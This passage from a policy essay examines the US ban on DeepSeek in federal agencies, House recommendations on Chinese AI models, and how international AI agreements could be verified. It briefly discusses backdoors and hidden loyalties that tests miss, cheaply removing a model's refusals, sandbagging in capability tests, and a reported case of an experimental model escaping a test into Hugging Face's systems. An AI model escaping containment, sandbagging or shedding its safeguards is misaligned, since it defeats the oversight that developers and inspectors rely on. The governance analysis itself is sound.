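DHS's stated reasons mostly concern DeepSeek's own service. Its servers are in China, where the authorities have broad powers to access private companies' infrastructure. Users give DeepSeek personal information when they create an account, and prompts from government employees could yield useful intelligence. DHS also cites research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Of the reasons that Bot Mutiny lists, only one applies to weights on an agency's own server: the models "may contain malware or other security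 vulnerabilities". That wording is tentative, and nobody has publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese model. The published reasons therefore support banning the app much more strongly than banning the weights. DHS also reviewed evidence that accompanied the council's recommendation, and that evidence may contain further reasons.

An agency that wanted to keep a DeepSeek product could request an exception in writing within 60 days of the order. It had to give a "compelling justification", such as harm to an essential function, and describe any alternative safeguards. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency decides on the requests. Counting from 24 July, the 60 days ended on 22 September, four weeks before the order appeared in the Federal Register. Agencies presumably received it earlier, but a supplier that first read it in October would have been too late to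 ask its government customers to apply. Until agencies have removed the products, DHS encourages them to monitor network traffic, log activity and control what data can leave. These measures resemble the sandbox, and DHS seems to consider them useful for a time but not enough.

The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", but does not define the phrase. It clearly covers a chatbot that runs DeepSeek's weights on an American server, and probably covers R1 1776, Perplexity's retrained version. A Llama model fine-tuned on DeepSeek's answers is a less clear case, since it contains none of DeepSeek's weights. Read literally, the phrase could even cover an ordinary payroll program that a contractor wrote with DeepSeek's help.

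These borderline cases are also the hardest to detect. Lineage tests can identify fine-tuned copies of DeepSeek's weights, but they are much less reliable for detecting distillation, and an agency has no good way to tell which model wrote a payroll program. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, describes third-party products as a major tracking challenge. Agencies will have to rely on what their suppliers declare.

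The order does not ban private use (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). Such orders bind organisations outside the government only as federal contractors or subcontractors (eCFR). The order names no other Chinese developer, so an agency could comply by replacing DeepSeek with Qwen, even though Alibaba, which develops Qwen, is subject to the same intelligence law.

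The Act also applies to American companies. The Defense Department removed the American developer Anthropic from its supply chain, and a federal appeals court backed the decision on a broad reading of the Act, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. The headline refers to a concern that contractors may now be more careful about publicizing disputes with the department. Exclusion under the Act is a judgement about the supplier and does not require its model to have failed a test.

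### What the House committees recommend

The House committees published their final report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on 20 November 2026. They found that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading website for open models over the previous year. In the latest independent ranking they reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

Their most important finding for auditors is that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Lamerton and Roger's experiment supports this, because their prepared prompts revealed nothing until the auditors knew whom the loyalty favoured. But someone could also train the same loyalty into an American model, and the same tests would probably miss it.

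Much of the evidence that Bot Mutiny lists for the growing risk concerns criminal use of the models rather than hidden differences in them. The committees cite the coding studies, which do bear on hidden differences but have the weaknesses described earlier. They also cite an assessment that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (now Z.ai) can build complete cyberattacks on its own. Its refusal rate fell from about 95% to between 3% and 6% after changes to the model that cost an estimated $4,400. In their foreword, the chairmen add that an attacker breached several large South Korean banks in September and October with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. These cases are alarming, but the criminals would have kept using the models even if Airbnb and every federal agency had stopped.

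The committees' 12 recommendations include an American initiative to develop open-weight models and a ban on Chinese models in federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions of critical infrastructure, with narrow waivers for federal use. The committees also propose systematic evaluation of Chinese models, a standard for recording where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials", which lists the models and other components inside a product. If Anysphere had published such a list for Composer 2, customers would not have needed an independent developer to discover that Composer 2 contained Moonshot's model.

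The chairmen compare the models to Huawei and ZTE equipment, which was cheap and spread through rural American networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. They argue that models are worse, because a renamed copy is harder to trace than a radio on a tower. DoorDash's estimates suggest that replacing a model is usually easier once a company knows where it is. If both are right, the bill of materials is the more urgent recommendation, because a later ban could not be enforced without good records, which would also make it easy to carry out.

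Another bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Buyers would learn more if the government published the same measurements for both countries' models.

### Decisions in Europe, South Korea and China

South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025, citing its data collection and possible leaks. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* that European Union agencies are instead evaluating Chinese models on secure infrastructure. Ofonagoro stresses that a model running locally still needs testing, access controls and oversight. The European approach deals with the data risk first and leaves the model's behaviour to be tested. It makes most sense for agencies that can afford both the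 servers and the testers.

China objected to the DHS order the day after it became public. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposes "overstretching the concept of national security" and politicising technology and trade. Mao also promised to protect the legitimate rights of Chinese companies.

China's rules are hardly more open to foreign AI. The Interim Measures apply the same standard to every service offered to the Chinese public, but an American company could meet it only by adopting Chinese censorship. The Measures do not cover a Chinese company that uses a foreign model only internally, much as the DHS order does not cover private American users of DeepSeek.

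### Should the developer's country decide?

Nobody can show that a Chinese or an American model is harmless, so the argument for excluding Chinese models on that ground applies equally to American ones. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that questioning a closed service cannot rule out a backdoor, and the leading American models are closed. Even their developers cannot be certain, because an outsider may have planted a backdoor by adding a few hundred documents to the training data. An agency that required proof that a model has no backdoor could not use any language model.

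A more defensible case for exclusion compares probabilities. Suppose using a model brings a benefit B, a hidden behaviour would cause a loss L, and the behaviour exists with probability q. If someone is sure to exploit it, the model is worth using only if

q < B / L.

Suppose a model saves $1 million a year, and an agency puts q at 10% if the model is Chinese and 1% if it is American. These figures are invented, but they show when the developer's country matters. The last two columns give the share of hidden behaviours a search must be able to detect before finding nothing would justify using the model. They are calculated with the formula from the section on hidden triggers.

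| Use | Possible loss | Highest acceptable q | Search needed for the Chinese model | Search needed for the American model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | $5 million | 20% | None | None |
| Internal company software | $50 million | 2% | Detects 82% | None |
| Control of a power grid | $10 billion | 0.01% | Detects 99.9% | Detects 99% |

Both models are acceptable for customer service without any search, but neither is acceptable for the power grid, because Microsoft's scanner found only 88% of one simple kind of backdoor and searches for loyalties do far worse. The developer's country changes the decision only in the middle row. The committees' proposal to keep Chinese models out of high-risk infrastructure functions is therefore reasonable, but the same reasoning would also exclude American models unless safeguards reduced the possible loss. A sandbox or a limited role reduces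 L, whatever the value of q.

The main disagreement is over q, and tests can do little to settle it. An American official can point to China's intelligence law and a Chinese official to America's surveillance law, and each will assign a higher q to the other country's models. Neither estimate requires evidence that a developer has planted anything. A government that excludes a developer on these grounds should say that it is judging the developer's circumstances, so that readers don't mistake the exclusion for a finding about the model.

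Testing every model to one standard avoids part of this dispute. Resistance to hijacking, the security of code and political slant are all measurable, and the results do not correlate closely with a model's country of origin. CAISI found DeepSeek's agents easy to hijack in 2025, but none of the publicly known attacks it tried on GLM-5.2 in 2026 worked. A common standard would also expose carelessly built American models, which a ban on Chinese models would not affect. Such tests still reveal little about rare triggers. Auditors would also need comparable access to every model, because otherwise a Chinese developer that publishes its weights would face a more thorough examination than an American one that does not.

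Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies expects companies and utilities left to choose for themselves to "ignore security and safety issues" in pursuit of lower costs. Labels would help buyers who do care, but a label giving only the country of origin would often mislead. Composer 2 has a Chinese base model and American training, and DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter model is Meta's Llama with further training on R1's answers. A useful label would name the base model, its version and the hash of the file, and give test results for the intended use. Kimi K2 Thinking's political slant was much stronger in Chinese than in English, so a single rating covering both languages would mislead customers who use only one.

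Buyers outside China and the United States usually choose between Chinese weights they can run themselves and an American service they can only rent. With the American service, their data may be accessed, the model may change without notice and the service may be cut off. Running the Chinese weights themselves avoids those three risks. Either model may have hidden behaviour, but anyone can search the Chinese weights for it, although few people have searched thoroughly. A Belgian hospital that wants summaries of patient records could reasonably choose Qwen on its own server, because its main worry is a leak and Chinese politics rarely comes up. A Belgian newspaper that wants a chatbot to answer readers' questions about Taiwan could just as reasonably choose the American service.

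## Verifying foreign models under an international agreement

A procurement ban affects only a country's own buyers and suppliers. To limit what another country develops, a government needs an agreement and a way to check that the other side is keeping it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have proposed an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and some kinds of research. Verification is a key part of the proposal because the parties do not trust each other. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a think tank in Washington.

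### Promises that inspectors could check

The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that each state's declarations about how it uses AI chips are accurate, and that it has no undeclared uses. The paper covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Whether inspectors could verify a state's promise depends heavily on what it promised.

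The easiest promise to check is how much computing power a state has used, because computing leaves physical traces. A data centre with N chips, each capable of F operations per second, can perform at most

C = N · F · t

operations in t seconds, and power meters show roughly how hard the chips worked. An inspector who has counted the chips can therefore set an upper limit on the training done there without seeing any code. However, a state could train a forbidden model on chips that it had declared as serving customers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic on the link between a data centre and the outside world, as raw evidence of how the chips were used. If a cluster was supposedly answering customers all day, the records should contain their questions and the answers.

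Undeclared chips are a bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts the smallest hidden site that outsiders can detect at about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent. The figure comes from a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps 40% of that in real training, so 10,000 of them would perform about 3.5 × 10²³ a day. A state could therefore train a powerful model at a site just too small for outsiders to detect, repeating DeepSeek-V3's training in about ten days or passing the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about a month.

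Limits on research would be harder to enforce than limits on training, because researchers can test many ideas on a few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 verification mechanisms, including ways to find secret projects and monitor organisations that do high-risk work, and ranks them by an informal judgement of their benefits and drawbacks.

Inspectors could also check that a declared test was run on a declared model. The developer would first commit to the weights by publishing their hash. Inspectors from both countries would then load the file onto a small cluster that both had searched and secured, choose the questions and watch the test. Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs are meant to give the same assurance without a shared cluster. The hardware would cost roughly $1 million for a model as large as Kimi K3, which at one byte per weight would fit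 on three $350,000 servers with 1.1 terabytes of chip memory each. Persuading a government to bring its best model would be much harder than paying for the hardware.

Showing that the model in use is the one inspectors tested takes more work. For open weights, anyone can compare hashes. For a closed service, the developer could log its answers and let inspectors reproduce a random sample with the tested file. As with re-running training segments, 300 replays would probably expose a switch that affected 1% of the answers. Replays work only if the same input reliably gives the same output, and Baker and colleagues outline ways to control the randomness. Replays would not detect a second model that a state runs in private, because that model's answers never enter the log.

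No test can prove that a model lacks a capability, and the model's owner may add that capability by fine-tuning after the inspectors leave. An agreement could set a narrower condition that inspectors can check, for example that an expert team with a fixed budget and permission to fine-tune the model cannot get it above a certain score on a declared test.

With current methods, inspectors cannot verify a promise that a model has no hidden purpose, even if they have the complete training record. If an agreement included such a promise, either side could accuse the other of breaking it, and the accused side could not prove that it had complied.

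| Promise | Best available methods | Readiness | How a state could still cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used | Chip counts, power meters, traffic records | Inspectors can count chips now; sensors need development | Small undeclared sites, mislabelled work |
| Declared test on a declared model | Shared cluster, attestation, zero-knowledge proofs | Possible with full access; remote methods need development | Submitting a weaker model than its best |
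| Model in use is the tested one | Hashes for open weights, replays for closed services | Hashes work now; replays need development | Running a second model privately |
| Model lacks a capability | Expert testing with fine-tuning | Only up to a stated effort | Sandbagging, later fine-tuning |
| Model has no hidden purpose | Examining the weights and training records | No adequate method | Choosing a purpose that nobody tests for |

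### Readiness and cost

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three depend on equipment: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work.

Security features inside the chips could reveal the most, but some existing chips may be so insecure that they need replacing. Replacing 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion, assuming a price of $30,000 each. States could add interception devices and sensors to their existing chips, although the strongest interception devices need redesigned hardware. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect states to be able to get around the equipment until much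 more research and construction has been done.

The methods that rely on people are nearly ready, but nobody knows how well they would work. Suppose each of the six layers had a 50% chance of exposing a violation. If the layers were independent, the six together would expose it 98% of the time (1 − 0.5⁶), and the three that rely on people would expose it 88% of the time. But a government that can keep its engineers loyal or frightened defeats both whistleblower programmes and interviews. Counting those two as one layer reduces the 88% to 75%.

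*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of sites as deployable now, though it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The paper also cites a four-level assurance scale for AI audits. The highest level includes short-notice inspections and destructive tests on sample chips, and the scale's designers consider it not yet feasible. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful, because access such as physical inspection can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. Readiness therefore depends partly on politics. *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop verification before any technical limit does.

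Detection also has to lead to a penalty. Suppose a state gains G by cheating undetected and loses P if the others catch it. Cheating doesn't pay if the probability of detection, d, satisfies

d > G / (G + P).

A 50% chance of detection is enough to deter a violation if the penalty equals the gain, but the chance has to exceed 91% if the penalty is only a tenth of the gain. *How to Catch a GPU* doesn't specify the response to a violation, so it can't show how good detection would have to be.

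### Joint testing and the Trump–Xi talks

Governments already test models together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them and did not take part in the network's first three joint exercises.

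In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 and compared their results. The second covered two open-weight models in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese. The testers used more than 6,000 translated prompts on five kinds of harm, and both AI models and people scored the answers. The third concerned agents that might leak private information, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks. Its main purpose was to learn how the choice of testing method affects the results.

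An agreement would need this kind of work, because rivals can't rely on a test that gives different results in different laboratories. But the members cooperate willingly, so the exercises provide little evidence about how the methods would work against a government with something to hide.

China and the United States have discussed AI mainly through their presidents, who met three times in 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Former US officials told Chow that such talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, so Chinese officials have good reason to be careful about what they disclose.

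Xi's visit to Washington in September ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). It produced smaller commitments, none of which gives either country a right to inspect anything. According to *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), the two sides agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November. Their militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

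Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the U.S.-China channel or what each side would tell the other. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese text calls it AI throughout. The name matters little, but a verifiable agreement would need a shared definition of the systems it covers.

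Before the third meeting, in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could involve China in the kind of work the international network does without it. But in September Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

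After the meeting, Bessent also announced that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview he spoke of "major military actions", which is a much narrower promise. Neither version appears in the Chinese account, the State Council's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In it, Xi calls for better communication on AI risks and for AI to remain under human control. By contrast, when Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments published the commitment.

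### How rivalry reduces access

The most capable models are becoming harder for foreigners to examine. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, it gave access only to selected American organisations because the model could find and exploit security flaws, as Shen (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post. In June the US government briefly limited foreign use of Anthropic's models.

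China may move in the same direction. Beijing is reportedly considering limits on overseas access to its best models, and Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen that China might come to see them as too dangerous to release, especially as open weights. Even a short delay limits auditors, who could test Kimi K3 only through Moonshot's service until the company released the weights on 27 July. DeepSeek's new approval process could cause longer delays or stop a release.

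Companies have good reasons to restrict dangerous models, but the restrictions also affect people who study the danger. Hall (2026), in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, reports that an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a test and got into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face investigated, commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model. Hanna Foerster, a researcher at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies give special access to people who study cyber defence, but academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

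Export controls can also make verification harder. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The limits may slow Chinese developers, but they also encourage them to train on Chinese chips in data centres in China, where American officials are less likely to see what they do. Baker and colleagues suggest that countries instead verify how exported chips are used, which could replace some sweeping bans. For that to work, China would have to accept monitoring equipment in its data centres, even though its regulator has already questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors in a chip.

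### Security risks of models that rivals cannot inspect

When officials can't examine a rival's model, they tend to judge it by what the rival could do with it. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, called Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. He gave no example of an attack (Stan, 2026, *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*). But the fear has some basis, since Anthropic itself restricted Mythos over its capabilities.

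American analysts reason similarly. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a CNAS report, argues that any Chinese company can serve as an instrument of state power, which is again a judgement about what the state could demand. Remler also describes a similar fear in China, where military commentators warned in 2023 that Western models, trained on data that reflects Western political values, could subtly influence their users.

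Preparing for the worst may be sensible for each country alone, but it can make both less safe. If each side assumes the other has trained its models for sabotage, each has a reason to build and hide its own attack models. Each then takes the other's increased secrecy as confirmation of its assumption.

Inspection could reduce these fears, but it carries risks too. An inspector who can read a model's weights may be able to copy them, and the copy would contain most of what the developer paid to train. The inspector might also find a weakness, such as a prompt that makes an agent hand over passwords. The inspector's government could then report the weakness or secretly exploit it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative therefore describes ideal verification as showing that a country follows the rules while protecting both sides' most important secrets.

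False alarms would be another danger. If inspectors checked 200 data centres every month and each check had a 1% chance of wrongly indicating a violation, they would get about 24 false alarms a year. Each could lead one nuclear power to accuse the other of a violation. The new incident channel would help, but only if the two governments first agreed what counts as an incident.

Countries that build no leading models depend on American or Chinese developers but would have no automatic right to see what inspectors found under a bilateral agreement. Remler proposes monthly meetings in which the United States would share information about Chinese AI with a core group of allies. That would help Japan more than Kenya, and neither would learn much about American models. Both countries belong to the international testing network, which could publish results for models from every country but can test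 only those it can get.

### Why military models are hardest to verify

Military models combine most of the problems above. They are secret, so outsiders may not know that a model exists, and armed forces have no reason to offer it to the public or to foreign testers. Even test results are sensitive, because an enemy would learn from them where the model fails.

Many military models also start as civilian ones, and auditing the civilian model would not show what the military had added. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted one of Meta's Llama models into a military assistant called ChatBIT. The same year, the American company Scale AI announced Defense Llama, a version of a newer Llama model for US national security work. Remler describes China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to make commercial advances available to its armed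 forces, although practical obstacles slow this.

Limits on computing power would not catch such a conversion. ChatBIT reportedly used a model with 13 billion parameters and 100,000 records of military dialogue. At an assumed 500 tokens per record, training on all of them once would take about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations (6 × 13 billion × 50 million). One H100 chip could do that in under three hours. Baker and colleagues' methods are meant for work that uses thousands of chips for months.

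The pledge Bessent described would be even harder to check because it concerns how the armed forces use a model. The same weights can be used to advise an officer or to send an order directly to a weapon, depending on the surrounding software. In Hall's article, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face similarly argues that the safety of civilian AI agents increasingly depends on the whole system around the model. An inspector could confirm that the software requires an officer's approval, but engineers could remove that step the day after the visit.

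Missile agreements handled a similar problem more successfully. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside (*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, 2026). The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so American inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons coming through a missile's canister, without opening it or learning much about the warhead's design. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty by 1991.

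AI chips can be counted much as missiles are, since both are physical objects that come from a small number of factories, but the comparison doesn't extend to the models themselves. No measurement separates a permitted model from a forbidden one the way the neutron count separated the two missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes methods for reading a model's internal workings as too immature to give evidence that experts everywhere would accept. Unlike a destroyed missile, a model that a state deletes in front of inspectors can survive as a copy on a few hard drives.
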